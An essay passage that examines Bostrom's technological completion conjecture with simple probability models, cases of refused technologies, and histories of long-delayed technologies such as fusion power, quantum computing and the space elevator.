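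Bostrom says the conjecture is not a tautology, because it could be false in two ways. A capability might be consistent with physical laws and material constraints but so hard to develop that people would never reach it, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even though research in general continued.

Philosophers have long argued about a much stronger claim, which the historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy named the principle of plenitude in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). In one version, every genuine possibility is eventually realised. Aristotle's example of a cloak that could be cut up but will wear out first looks like a counterexample. A defender can reply that the principle concerns kinds of events, and that people do cut up other cloaks. Bostrom protects his conjecture similarly by referring to basic capabilities instead of devices.

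The principle of plenitude is supposed to follow from the nature of possibility or from endless time, while Bostrom's conjecture depends on people continuing to do research. Endless time alone would not ensure that every possibility is realised. Bostrom notes that a closed system with a finite number of states must eventually stay in one state or repeat itself. It needn't visit every state first. A traffic light, for example, could run for ever without showing red and green together.

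### Why neglected capabilities might still arrive

Bostrom argues that research choices affect when capabilities arrive but not, in the long run, which ones do. If governments fund one field and neglect another, work in the funded field may still lead indirectly to the capability that the neglected field would have produced. Or scientific instruments and general understanding may improve until even a tiny effort is enough to develop it directly. The first human genome sequence, for example, took an international project 13 years and cost billions of dollars. Twenty years later, a single laboratory could sequence a person's genome in about a day for less than $1,000.

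In a footnote, Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box that represents all the basic capabilities. How someone pours the sand determines where it piles up first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. The comparison assumes much of what he needs to show, because it treats the box as having no sealed compartments and no leaks. Some capabilities may be out of reach, like the encrypted lock whose key nobody can find, and people can lose capabilities they once had. Until 2003, airline passengers could cross the Atlantic in about three and a half hours on Concorde, and no airline has offered that since.

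Bostrom considers the problem of sealed compartments later in the paper, where he asks what could keep humanity from ever reaching a "posthuman" condition, meaning one radically different from human life so far. A long series of difficult steps would only delay it, provided each step was feasible. It would be blocked permanently only if every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, depended on enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors and that engineers couldn't develop by trial and error or assemble from separately tested parts. The sociologist Charles Perrow found that attempts to make complex systems safer often add complexity and with it new ways to fail. Bostrom thinks it unlikely that such barriers would block every route.

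This is a good reply when the outcome is broad and people could reach it in many ways. It is weaker as a defence of the completion conjecture, which says that people will obtain *all* the important basic capabilities. If only one route leads to one of these capabilities and a complexity barrier blocks that route, the conjecture is false, even if many routes lead to the others.

Bostrom also asks people who doubt that a technology will ever exist whether they doubt that it is feasible or only that it will come soon. Do they think nobody will develop it in 50 years, in 200 years or in 10,000? Many sceptics would probably find that they doubt only the timing.

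### What indefinite effort can achieve

The answer for 10,000 years depends on how the chance of success changes over time. If researchers have a constant chance *p* of succeeding each year, the probability that they have succeeded after *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ.

With a 1 per cent chance each year, the cumulative probability reaches 63 per cent after a century and 99.996 per cent after a thousand years. Given enough time, any constant annual chance above zero brings it as close to 1 as one likes.

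The chance may not stay constant, however. If it is *h*(*t*) per year at time *t*, then the probability of ever succeeding is

1 − exp(−*H*), where *H* = ∫₀^∞ *h*(*t*) d*t*.

Suppose the chance of success begins at 1 per cent a year and falls as exp(−*t*/50), so that it drops by nearly two-thirds every 50 years. Then *H* is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, and the probability of ever succeeding is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. The probability of having succeeded would be 27 per cent after 50 years and 38.8 per cent after 200. All later years together would add about half a percentage point.

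A falling chance doesn't always lead to this result. If it falls as 0.01/(1 + *t*/50), it approaches zero slowly enough for *H* to grow without limit. The probability of success is then 78 per cent after a thousand years and 93 per cent after 10,000, and it tends to 1. Bostrom similarly argues that a civilisation that keeps collapsing and recovering will eventually break out of the cycle with probability one, unless its chance of doing so converges to zero fast enough.

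The yearly chance of success could fall because researchers have already tried the most promising approaches, experts retire without training successors, or people lose interest. Better tools would raise it. If it started at 0.01 per cent and doubled every 50 years, the probability of success within 500 years would be more than 99.9 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent if it stayed constant. Bostrom's argument about improving tools is therefore a claim that the yearly chance will rise, or at least won't fall too quickly. The history of technology gives this some support, but the record mostly covers problems that people have solved.

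The chance may also have been zero from the start, as it was for alchemists who used only chemistry. Continued effort makes success more likely if success is possible, but a long run of failures is a reason to doubt that it is. Someone might begin by thinking it equally likely that a project has a 1 per cent chance of success each year and that it has no chance at all. After 200 years of failure, they should put the probability that it has any chance at only 12 per cent.

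### Collapse, stagnation and lock-in

The conjecture applies only if development continues, so a forecast also needs evidence that it will. Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30 per cent chance of dying out within five centuries, and that the astronomer Martin Rees put its chance of surviving this century at no better than even. Bostrom warns that these estimates may be too pessimistic, because scholars who consider the danger severe are more likely to write books about it.

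Leslie's figure, spread evenly over the five centuries, gives an extinction risk of about 0.07 per cent a year. If that risk continued, a technology with a constant 1 per cent chance of arriving each year would have a 93 per cent chance of arriving before extinction. A technology with a 0.01 per cent chance each year would have only a 12 per cent chance. People might therefore never obtain the harder technology, even if the completion conjecture is true.

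A collapse that people survive is less of a threat to the conjecture. Bostrom observes that every collapse in history has been local and that other societies carried on. He finds it hard to think of a worldwide collapse that would leave survivors but permanently prevent them from rebuilding. An endless cycle of collapse and recovery would require some mechanism that always stopped civilisation from advancing too far but never destroyed it.

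People could also decide to stop technological development. Bostrom thinks enough people would have to turn against research, and they would need a way to enforce the decision on every country and underground movement and keep it in force for tens of thousands of years. Enforcement might require mind control or worldwide surveillance powerful enough to transform human life anyway. He considers permanent stagnation unlikely, but allows that a very stable political system with much greater powers of surveillance might choose to preserve the status quo.

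These difficulties apply mainly to stopping technological development as a whole. A government that wanted to prevent one capability could let most other research continue, which would arouse far less opposition. Such a ban would still make the conjecture false, but it would become harder to enforce as advances in other fields made the forbidden technology easier to build.

### Technologies people have declined

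People already refuse some technologies. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, argues that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Many possible machines have no value, such as one that spreads caviar on roads. These don't count against Bostrom's claim, which is limited to important capabilities. But Grace also lists technologies that she thinks would be valuable and that people have slowed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate).

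Some of her examples show how such restraint can end or fail. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria in the 1970s, even though the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban ended in the 2000s. Countries have mostly avoided altering the genes of human babies, even without an explicit agreement, but a researcher in China did it and went to prison.

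Grace's colleagues have studied a few cases in more depth. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases: nuclear power, geoengineering, and trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. It dates the earliest resistance to 1964, when a company cancelled a nuclear power station at Bodega Bay, California.

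Two of these cases don't contradict the conjecture, because people have the capability and only limit its use. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, while France gets most of its electricity from it. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, researchers ran at least 60 trials that deliberately infected participants between 1970 and 2018. Doctors therefore knew how to run such trials when regulators and ethics boards kept them from being used to speed up the first Covid vaccines.

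Geoengineering is a better test, because nobody has yet developed a system for cooling the planet. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo spread reflective particles through the upper atmosphere and cooled the world by about half a degree, so doing the same deliberately should work in principle. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, against worldwide benefits of roughly $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Governments hold back because they don't know enough about the risks, and opposition from most climate scientists and some environmental groups prevents research into those risks.

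Refusal can also slow development by giving engineers less practice. Nuclear power stations became cheaper as engineers built more of them, until about 1970. AI Impacts argues that regulation and public opposition then reduced construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them more cheaply and safely. This goes against Bostrom's expectation that neglected technologies get easier to develop, although engineers may still benefit from progress in materials or computing. AI Impacts also questions how strong the temptation was in these cases, because much of the benefit would have gone to the public and not to whoever built the technology.

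None of these refusals has lasted long on the timescale of the conjecture. If a worldwide refusal had a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, it would have a 55 per cent chance of lasting 60 years but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, a refusal would need a yearly chance of ending of about 0.007 per cent. It would almost certainly last the first 60 years, but it would be less than twice as likely to do so as the refusal with a 1 per cent yearly chance of ending. Sixty years of restraint is therefore very weak evidence about whether a refusal will last for millennia.

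Permanent refusal would be harder still with several independent countries. If ten countries each had a separate 1 per cent chance of developing a forbidden technology in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be nearly 10 per cent. The real chances aren't independent, because scientists and governments influence one another across borders, but a permanent refusal would still have to hold in every country.

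Grace criticises the habit of treating a temporary delay as no delay at all. She doesn't claim that people can refuse a technology for ever, so someone who accepts Bostrom's conjecture can agree with her completely. Her evidence is useful against forecasts for the next few decades, since a thirty-year ban could make them wrong.

### What rests on the conjecture

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom repeats the conjecture and concludes that if people will eventually obtain a dangerous capability anyway, they may do better to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that defences come first.

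Bostrom also writes about technological maturity, the state in which a civilisation has obtained nearly all the capabilities that physics allows. The completion conjecture doesn't guarantee that state. People might obtain each capability eventually but never have nearly all of them at once, either because they lose old ones or because the list is endless. Bostrom's box has a finite volume, which rules out an endless list, but to reach maturity people would also have to keep or recover what they had learned.

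In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and govern it well, and asks what would then give life meaning. He expects that at technological maturity human nature will be "entirely malleable" and human effort will serve no practical purpose. Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, gives examples such as tiny robots that exercise people's bodies while they sleep and brain editing that replaces study. The Independent describes this future as possibly "years or millennia away". One can ask how people should live in such a world without believing it will ever exist, so the philosophical question doesn't depend on the conjecture. The conjecture does matter if the book is also meant to prepare people for a world they are likely to reach.

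Bostrom's simulation argument, from 2003, has a more complicated relationship to the conjecture. He estimated that simulating all the thoughts in human history would take at most about 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10⁴² a second. A technologically mature civilisation could therefore run vast numbers of such simulations. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations like ours that reach this stage, *g* the fraction of those that run simulations, and *N* the average number that each of these runs. If simulated and original histories contain about the same number of people, the fraction of people who are simulated is

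*fgN*/(*fgN* + 1).

If *f* and *g* are each 1 per cent and *N* is a million, then 99 per cent of people are simulated. Bostrom concludes that either almost no civilisations reach maturity, or almost none of those that do run these simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. He does not assume that *f* is high, so anyone who thinks that key technologies will stay out of reach can accept the first alternative. The completion conjecture makes that alternative harder to accept, unless development usually stops.

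Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) state their assumptions about future technology unusually clearly in *Eternity in six hours*, a study of whether a civilisation could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. They assume that, in the long run, people will be able to do for themselves "anything possible in the natural world", and that any task that can be performed can be automated. From these assumptions they infer that people could plausibly have artificial intelligence and self-replicating machines within the next few millennia.

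The assumption about nature is narrower than Bostrom's conjecture, since it covers only what nature already does. But it is broader than the existence proofs in the previous section, because it implies that people can eventually copy every natural process, by whatever route. Armstrong and Sandberg support it by saying that humans have generally been good at copying nature. They acknowledge that it's easy to show that a machine is consistent with known physics, and much harder to say when, how or whether anyone could build it.

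Their plan begins with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and launch material into orbit around the Sun, where it becomes more solar collectors, which power more mining. They assume that each round of processing takes five years and that half the planet's material is usable. Growth is then exponential, and the machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years. The finished collectors capture a third of the Sun's output, and half of that energy goes into the probes as they are launched.

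Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself at its destination, and a rocket to slow down when it arrives. The launch times depend on the type of rocket and the mass of the replicator:

| Rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies targeted | Time with a 30-gram replicator | Time with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
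| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the title therefore depend on a replicator that weighs 30 grams, including its AI and arms. Armstrong and Sandberg call this mass not unreasonable and point out that a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. But an acorn grows in soil, air and water, while the replicator would probably have to start on an asteroid. The 500-tonne figure comes from a much more conservative 1980 design by Robert Freitas. Even 11,400 years is short on a cosmic scale, so the heavier machine would not change their main conclusion.

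Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust between galaxies the most vulnerable. If there were ten times as many large dust particles, it would be hard to send probes beyond our local group of galaxies. Because people could apparently spread so far with so little energy, Armstrong and Sandberg find the absence of any sign of aliens doing the same more puzzling. One explanation they discuss is that technology can advance much less than they assumed, perhaps because automation or the lifespan of machines is limited. The absence of such signs is weak evidence for this explanation, because we would also expect to see none if intelligent life were extremely rare.

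They also suggest that a dominant group might send "police probes" across the universe to stop anyone else from expanding, and that these could stay in place indefinitely with suitable backups. Such probes could also enforce a ban on a capability their makers had never developed. Research could then continue forever without anyone obtaining that capability, and Bostrom's conjecture would be false in the second way he described.

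## Technologies that were possible long before they were practical

Even if civilisation eventually obtains every important capability, a forecast for this century depends on how long each one takes. Some technologies have taken several generations to get from a known principle to a useful machine, and others have not got there yet.

| Technology | Principle known | First working device | Practical use | Main obstacle |
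|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computer (Babbage's Analytical Engine) | 1830s | 1940s, with electrical parts | 1940s | Cost |
| Field-effect transistor with an insulated gate | 1925 | 1959–60 | 1964 | Electrons trapped at the surface |
| Laser | 1917 | 1960 | 1960s | Nobody tried to build one until the 1950s |
| Space elevator | 1895 | None | None | No cable strong and long enough |
| Nuclear pulse propulsion (Project Orion) | 1946 | None (a model flew on chemical explosives in 1959) | None | Test-ban treaty and lack of funding |
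| Quantum computer | 1980–85 | 1998 | None established | Errors |
| Fusion power | 1920 | 2022, by one measure of energy gain | None | Unstable plasma |

Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which he never finished, would have been a mechanical computer with a memory, a separate processor and programs on punched cards. In 1991, the Science Museum in London got a simpler Babbage design working, Difference Engine No. 2, which calculates mathematical tables. Its engineers kept to the precision that Babbage's contemporaries could achieve. This is evidence against the common explanation that Victorian metalworking held Babbage back, but it doesn't prove that Victorian engineers could have built the much bigger Analytical Engine. Funding was another obstacle, because the government withdrew its support in 1842, after Babbage had spent over £17,000 of its money on an earlier engine without finishing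 it. Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son, completed a small difference engine in 1853 but found only two buyers.

Julius Lilienfeld's 1925 patent application described a transistor in which an electric field would control the current through a thin layer of semiconductor. When William Shockley's group at Bell Labs tried this in 1945, the field had almost no effect. John Bardeen worked out that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the material underneath. In the late 1950s, Mohamed Atalla found that growing a layer of oxide on clean silicon removed most of the traps, which let him and Dawon Kahng build a working transistor of this kind. Lilienfeld had left out an effect he didn't know about, and Drexler's designs could have the same problem.

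The main parts of the first laser were available decades before anyone built it. In 1917 Albert Einstein showed that light can stimulate an atom to emit more light of the same kind. Theodore Maiman's first laser, in 1960, consisted mainly of a synthetic ruby and a photographer's flash lamp. Chemists had made synthetic rubies since about 1900, and flash lamps dated from the 1930s. Earlier researchers had lacked the idea of using Einstein's effect to amplify light, and a reason to do so.

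A space elevator would be a cable hanging from beyond geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, that vehicles could climb. Each part of the cable has to support everything below it, so the cable must get thicker towards that orbit. If the material has density ρ (in kilograms per cubic metre) and can bear a stress σ (in pascals), the cross-section must grow by a factor of

exp(4.84 × 10⁷ ρ/σ).

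For Kevlar, the fibre in bulletproof vests, this factor is about 260 million. In 2018 researchers at Tsinghua University reported bundles of carbon nanotubes strong enough to reduce it to about 3, but the bundles were only centimetres long.

Project Orion was a plan to propel a spaceship by exploding nuclear bombs behind it. Stanislaw Ulam had the idea in 1946, and a team in California worked on it from 1958 to 1965. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, which made it illegal to test the ship. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had worked on the project, also blamed the Defense Department, NASA's leaders and other scientists for its end. Nobody has shown that a full-sized ship would have survived the explosions.

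### The Lawson criterion

There was excellent evidence from the start that fusion power was possible. The astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that stars run on fusion, and by 1939 physicists had worked out the main reactions. Most reactor designs use deuterium and tritium, which fuse more easily than ordinary hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be hot enough for them to collide at high speed. At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons.

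In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at the British laboratory at Harwell, calculated what a useful fusion reactor would have to achieve. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) reviews the resulting Lawson criterion, which relates a plasma's density, its temperature and the time it holds its energy to its gain. Gain is the energy the plasma releases divided by the energy supplied.

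The version for a plasma that keeps itself hot is simple to derive. Each reaction produces a neutron, which escapes, and a helium nucleus, which stays behind and heats the plasma with energy ε. If a cubic metre contains *n* nuclei, half of each kind, this heating supplies *n*²⟨σ*v*⟩ε/4 watts, where ⟨σ*v*⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at a given temperature. The plasma holds 3*nT* of heat, with the temperature *T* in units of energy, and loses that much in a confinement time τ. Heating makes up for the losses if

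*n*²⟨σ*v*⟩ε/4 ≥ 3*nT*/τ.

Rearranging this and multiplying both sides by *T* gives a condition on the product of density, temperature and confinement time:

*nT*τ ≥ 12*T*²/(⟨σ*v*⟩ε).

The right-hand side is smallest near 15 kiloelectronvolts (keV), or about 170 million degrees. Ignoring heat lost as radiation, the product must then be about 3 × 10²¹ keV-seconds per cubic metre. A magnetic reactor might hold 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far fewer than the molecules in the same volume of air, so it would have to keep its heat for about two seconds. A laser reactor holds its fuel together for about a ten-billionth of a second, but compresses it to roughly a trillion times the density of the fuel in a magnetic reactor.

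Density and time can therefore make up for each other, but temperature can't make up for either. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, caution against judging a claim about the product without checking the temperature. Experiments at Sandia National Laboratories have passed 10²¹, but at only 2.6 keV, which is far too cold.

### Why the plasma escaped

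Lawson's calculation gives the required confinement time but doesn't show how to achieve it. Many early machines passed a strong current through the plasma so that the current's magnetic field would squeeze the plasma away from the walls. If the column of plasma narrows slightly at one point, the field there gets stronger and squeezes it further until the column breaks. If the column bends, the field is stronger on the inside of the bend and pushes the column further out. Small disturbances therefore grow until the plasma hits the wall.

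In 1957 physicists at Harwell detected neutrons from a large fusion machine called ZETA and took them as a sign of fusion in a hot plasma. They withdrew the claim in May 1958 because instabilities in the plasma had produced the neutrons. ITER's *When fusion was almost there* quotes Amasa Bishop, who directed the US fusion programme, as hoping for a full-scale power-producing device "within the next decade or two".

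Machines that avoided the worst instabilities still lost their plasma much too fast. Theorists had expected particles to drift out slowly as they collided, but many experiments seemed to follow a rule that David Bohm had proposed in the 1940s, in which plasma spreads at a rate of *kT*/16*eB*, where *e* is the electron's charge and *B* is the strength of the magnetic field. At 15 keV and 5 teslas, the rate is 188 square metres a second. A plasma one metre in radius would then escape in about 5 milliseconds, but it needed to last two seconds.

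Magnetic fusion would have been practically hopeless if Bohm's rule had been a law of nature. But in 1968 Soviet physicists reported much better confinement than the rule predicted. They used a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber with a strong magnetic field along the ring and a current through the plasma. British scientists took a laser to Moscow to measure the plasma's temperature and confirmed the result in 1969. In 1997 the Joint European Torus, a tokamak near Oxford, released about two-thirds as much fusion power as its heaters put into the plasma.

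### The National Ignition Facility

Laser fusion had a similar history. It works by heating the outside of a small fuel capsule so suddenly that the outer layer blows off and drives the rest inwards. According to *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (2024), John Nuckolls of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory showed that compressing the fuel this way might cut the necessary laser energy to 10 kilojoules or less. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), the laboratory's giant laser in California, eventually needed about 200 times as much.

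*Will NIF Work* (2009) compares idealised calculations published in 1972 with what happens in a real fuel capsule. When a light fluid pushes against a denser one, any ripple at the boundary grows, much as water poured on top of oil sinks through it in fingers. In a capsule, these growing ripples mix the shell into the fuel, which cools the fuel.

Later experts were too pessimistic. In a 2013 experiment, NIF fired 1.8 megajoules (MJ) of laser energy and got only 0.014 MJ of fusion energy. *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024) recounts that industry experts and US government reports then concluded that the existing machine couldn't release more energy than its laser delivered. *Inertial fusion without compression does not work either with or without nanoplasmonics* (Földes, 2020) cited an estimate that releasing more energy than the laser delivered would take 3.5 to 4 MJ of laser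 energy.

On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility's laser delivered 2.05 MJ to a fusion target. Nuclear News' *Breakeven breakthrough at the National Ignition Facility* (2022) reported a fusion yield of 3.15 MJ, a gain of about 1.5. But the laser had drawn some 300 MJ from the grid, so the yield was only 1 per cent of the electricity used, as Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long awaited fusion milestone* pointed out.

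On 7 April 2025, the record rose to 8.6 MJ, produced with 2.08 MJ of laser energy, a gain of 4.13. Part of the improvement came from a change to the capsule's shell, which contains tungsten to shield the fuel from X-rays. *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) explains that the tungsten used to sit in a layer with sharp edges, where instabilities could start. Making its concentration rise and fall gradually gave up to 2.2 times the yield of a comparable earlier shot. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) has limited the laser to 1.9 MJ while it repairs worn equipment. It also plans an upgrade to 2.6 MJ, which could allow yields above 30 MJ.

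Even 30 MJ would be far too little for a power station with NIF's laser. If the station turned 40 per cent of its heat into electricity, each shot would have to release 750 MJ, 87 times the record, just to supply the 300 MJ of electricity the laser uses. A laser that turned 10 per cent of its electricity into light would reduce this to 52 MJ, about six times the record. The station would also have to fire several times a second, whereas NIF fires about once a day. Inertia Enterprises (2026), which has raised $450 million to commercialise NIF's method, is therefore working with the laboratory on more advanced laser components and ways of making fuel targets quickly.

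### ITER and the private reactors

ITER, a tokamak that an international partnership is building in southern France, should eventually release ten times the power put into its plasma, but it won't generate electricity. According to Qubit's *Éveket késik az ITER, a világ legnagyobb fúziósenergia-reaktora, de megéri rá várni* (2024), its builders originally planned to start it in 2016 and begin the main fusion experiments in 2020. In 2014 the departing director said the project wouldn't survive if the start slipped even to 2025. Operation is now scheduled to begin in 2034 and deuterium-tritium experiments in 2039, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*.

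The latest delay came from a manufacturing problem, not from plasma physics. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* reports that leak tests in 2021 revealed cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep in the cooling system of a heat shield. Stress from bending and welding, combined with chlorine left from silver plating, had caused the cracks, and engineers had to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe. Assembly has gone better recently, and by October 2026 engineers had installed six of the reactor's nine main sections and the last major part of its core had arrived.

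Private companies promise to be much quicker. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building a tokamak called SPARC near Boston. Its magnets use newer superconductors and produce a field of about 12 teslas, compared with ITER's 5. For plasmas of similar shape and stability, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the field, so SPARC can be far smaller than ITER.

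POWER Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* put the company's total funding at $4 billion in July 2026. SPARC was then about 80 per cent complete, and the chief executive had no new completion date to give. An Interesting Engineering report from May, quoted in Brothers Judd Blog's *THE FUTURE ALWAYS HAPPENS FASTER THAN YOU EXPECT* (2026), gave 2027 as SPARC's planned start. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) expects its first power station, ARC, to supply 400 megawatts in the early 2030s and has published five peer-reviewed papers on the physics. The papers are high-quality exploratory engineering, but some of their predictions await data from SPARC. Fusion power was always physically possible, though the chief executive says the company is turning "what once was impossible into inevitable". When it becomes practical still depends on SPARC, which has not yet been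 switched on.

Other companies' milestones should be compared with what a power station requires. General Fusion (2026) announced in October that it had heated plasma to 1.1 keV, less than a tenth of the best temperature for Lawson's product, and hopes to start its first plant around 2035. Proctor (2026), in *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*, reports Fuse's claim to have made 1.27 trillion neutrons in one shot. Even if every neutron came from a deuterium-tritium reaction, the shot would have released less than four joules of fusion energy. NIF's record shot released over two million times as much. Pacific Fusion broke ground in August on a machine that it hopes will, by 2030, release more energy than it stores.

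A reactor that achieves this will still have to make its own tritium, withstand years of bombardment by fast neutrons and produce electricity at a competitive price. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) describes the promise of unlimited clean energy from magnetic fusion as untenable. ITER's director, Pietro Barabaschi, is less pessimistic but said in 2024 that commercial use by 2040 was unlikely even if someone proved fusion's viability that day.

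### Quantum computers

The delay has been shorter for quantum computing. Paul Benioff described a quantum-mechanical model of a computer in 1980, Richard Feynman proposed using quantum systems to simulate physics in 1981, and Deutsch described a universal quantum computer in 1985. There was little practical reason to build one until 1994, when Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let it factor large numbers quickly and so break widely used codes. In 1998, researchers ran the first simple algorithms on two quantum bits, or qubits.

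Qubits are extremely sensitive to their surroundings, and many physicists thought that errors would always overwhelm a long calculation. In the late 1990s several groups proved that they needn't. If the error rate of each operation is below a certain threshold, and the errors are not too strongly correlated, engineers can spread one logical qubit over many physical ones and make its error rate as small as they like. For a common scheme called the surface code, the logical error rate is roughly

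*p*ₗ ∝ (*p*/*p*ₜₕ)^((*d*+1)/2),

where *p* is the physical error rate, *p*ₜₕ the threshold and *d* the size of the code. Above the threshold, a bigger code makes matters worse.

In December 2024 Google published results from a chip called Willow that operated clearly below the threshold. Each increase of two in *d* cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.14, down to 0.143 per cent per cycle at *d* = 7, which took 101 qubits. A long calculation might need an error rate nearer one in a trillion. At Willow's rate of improvement, that would take a code with *d* = 63 and about 8,000 physical qubits for every logical one. If better hardware raised the factor to 10, about 1,500 would be enough. Google also found that bursts of correlated errors struck about once an hour in a related test, and engineers will have to prevent or correct them.

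Theorists have meanwhile lowered their estimates of the hardware needed. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking standard 2,048-bit encryption would take 20 million noisy qubits. Gidney reduced the estimate to less than a million in 2025, and in February 2026 researchers at the company Iceberg Quantum reduced it to below 100,000 by using a different error-correcting code. A forecast based on the 2019 estimate would already be out of date, even though nobody has yet used Shor's algorithm to factor a number that an ordinary computer couldn't factor easily.

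### Which delays came from missing knowledge

Lilienfeld didn't know about trapped electrons, and Bishop didn't know how badly plasma would leak, so neither could have allowed for the problem in a schedule. Engineers do know that they lack a long enough strong cable for the space elevator and precise enough control for the quantum computer. They can measure how far short they are, although they may not know how to make up the difference.

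Cost is harder to classify. Deutsch would count it as missing knowledge, since somebody might always find a cheaper method, and electrical parts did eventually make computers affordable. But a government that wanted an Analytical Engine enough could have kept paying Babbage's engineers without waiting for a discovery. Fusion's delays also had more than one cause. In 1976 US officials drew up five spending plans. The largest was projected to produce a demonstration plant around 1990, and the smallest was projected never to produce one. Congress later spent less than the smallest plan called for.

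Better physics might have helped Orion's designers reduce the fallout, which would have weakened the case for a ban, but governments would still have had to change the treaty to make Orion legal. The laser went unbuilt for most of the time it was possible because nobody wanted one.

A technology can also work and still disappear, as Concorde did. The Anglo-French supersonic airliner entered service in 1976. Airlines had taken out options on more than 70, but only British Airways and Air France bought any, seven each. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and its sonic boom led the United States and other countries to ban supersonic flights over land. A crash near Paris killed 113 people in 2000, demand fell, and in 2003 Airbus decided to stop supporting the aircraft. Engineers could still build a supersonic airliner, but many of Concorde's suppliers and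 production tools are gone, so they would have to pay for much of the development again.

### Nine years from "moonshine" to a reactor

Some technologies arrive much sooner than experts expect. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, and in 1954 a Soviet reactor began supplying electricity to the grid.

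Rutherford was right about the method he knew, which was to fire protons at nuclei. Nearly all the protons missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. Leo Szilard later said that, the day after newspapers reported Rutherford's remarks, he realised a neutron might free two more from a nucleus, each of which could do the same. He patented the idea of such a chain reaction but didn't know which element would sustain one. At the end of 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that neutrons split uranium, and physicists soon showed that each split releases more than one new neutron on average.

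The reactor then took less than four years, with ample funding from a wartime government. It was also much easier to build than a fusion reactor. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), fission sustains itself once the fuel reaches criticality, the point at which each split causes on average one more. Fermi's team could reach that point by stacking uranium and graphite at room temperature. Scientists understood that fusion powers the Sun before they knew that fission existed, yet fission reached the grid first. An observer in 1937 who ranked the two by how well people understood them would have got the order wrong.

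### Why the cases give no average delay

The average delay in the table is a poor guide to how long nanotechnology or thinking machines will take, because the table contains technologies that became famous for being late. It leaves out technologies that were adopted quickly, such as X-rays, which doctors used within months of Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery in 1895. It also leaves out forgotten projects, since somebody who gave up on an unworkable engine in 1880, for example, probably doesn't appear in any history.

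Even a complete list of the technologies people are waiting for at a given time would make the usual wait look longer than it is. Suppose that each year inventors have one idea that takes 5 years to develop and one that takes 50. At any time, 5 quick ideas and 50 slow ones are unfinished, so 91 per cent of the list is slow, although only half of all ideas are. A list of finished technologies would make the usual wait look too short, because it leaves out the ones that will take longest and the ones that will never work.

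The starting dates are also a matter of choice. Einstein's 1917 paper was about how atoms and radiation reach equilibrium, and nobody read it as a plan for a laser. Counted from the detailed proposal by Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes in 1958, the delay is 2 years instead of 43. Tsiolkovsky's 1895 space elevator was a tower standing on the ground, and the idea of a hanging cable dates from 1960. Historians choose the earlier dates because they know what came later, and they have no reason to search old journals for the principles of machines that failed.

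People remember forecasts just as selectively. Homi Bhabha's 1955 prediction that people would control fusion energy within twenty years appears in many histories of fusion, but hardly anyone quotes the more cautious forecasts from the same period, which were right. Time's *The Atomic Future* reported at the time that Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion power a long-range project. Three years later, according to Time's *Monster Conference*, nearly all the scientists at a conference in Geneva agreed that it was many years off.

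### Studies of delays and forecasts

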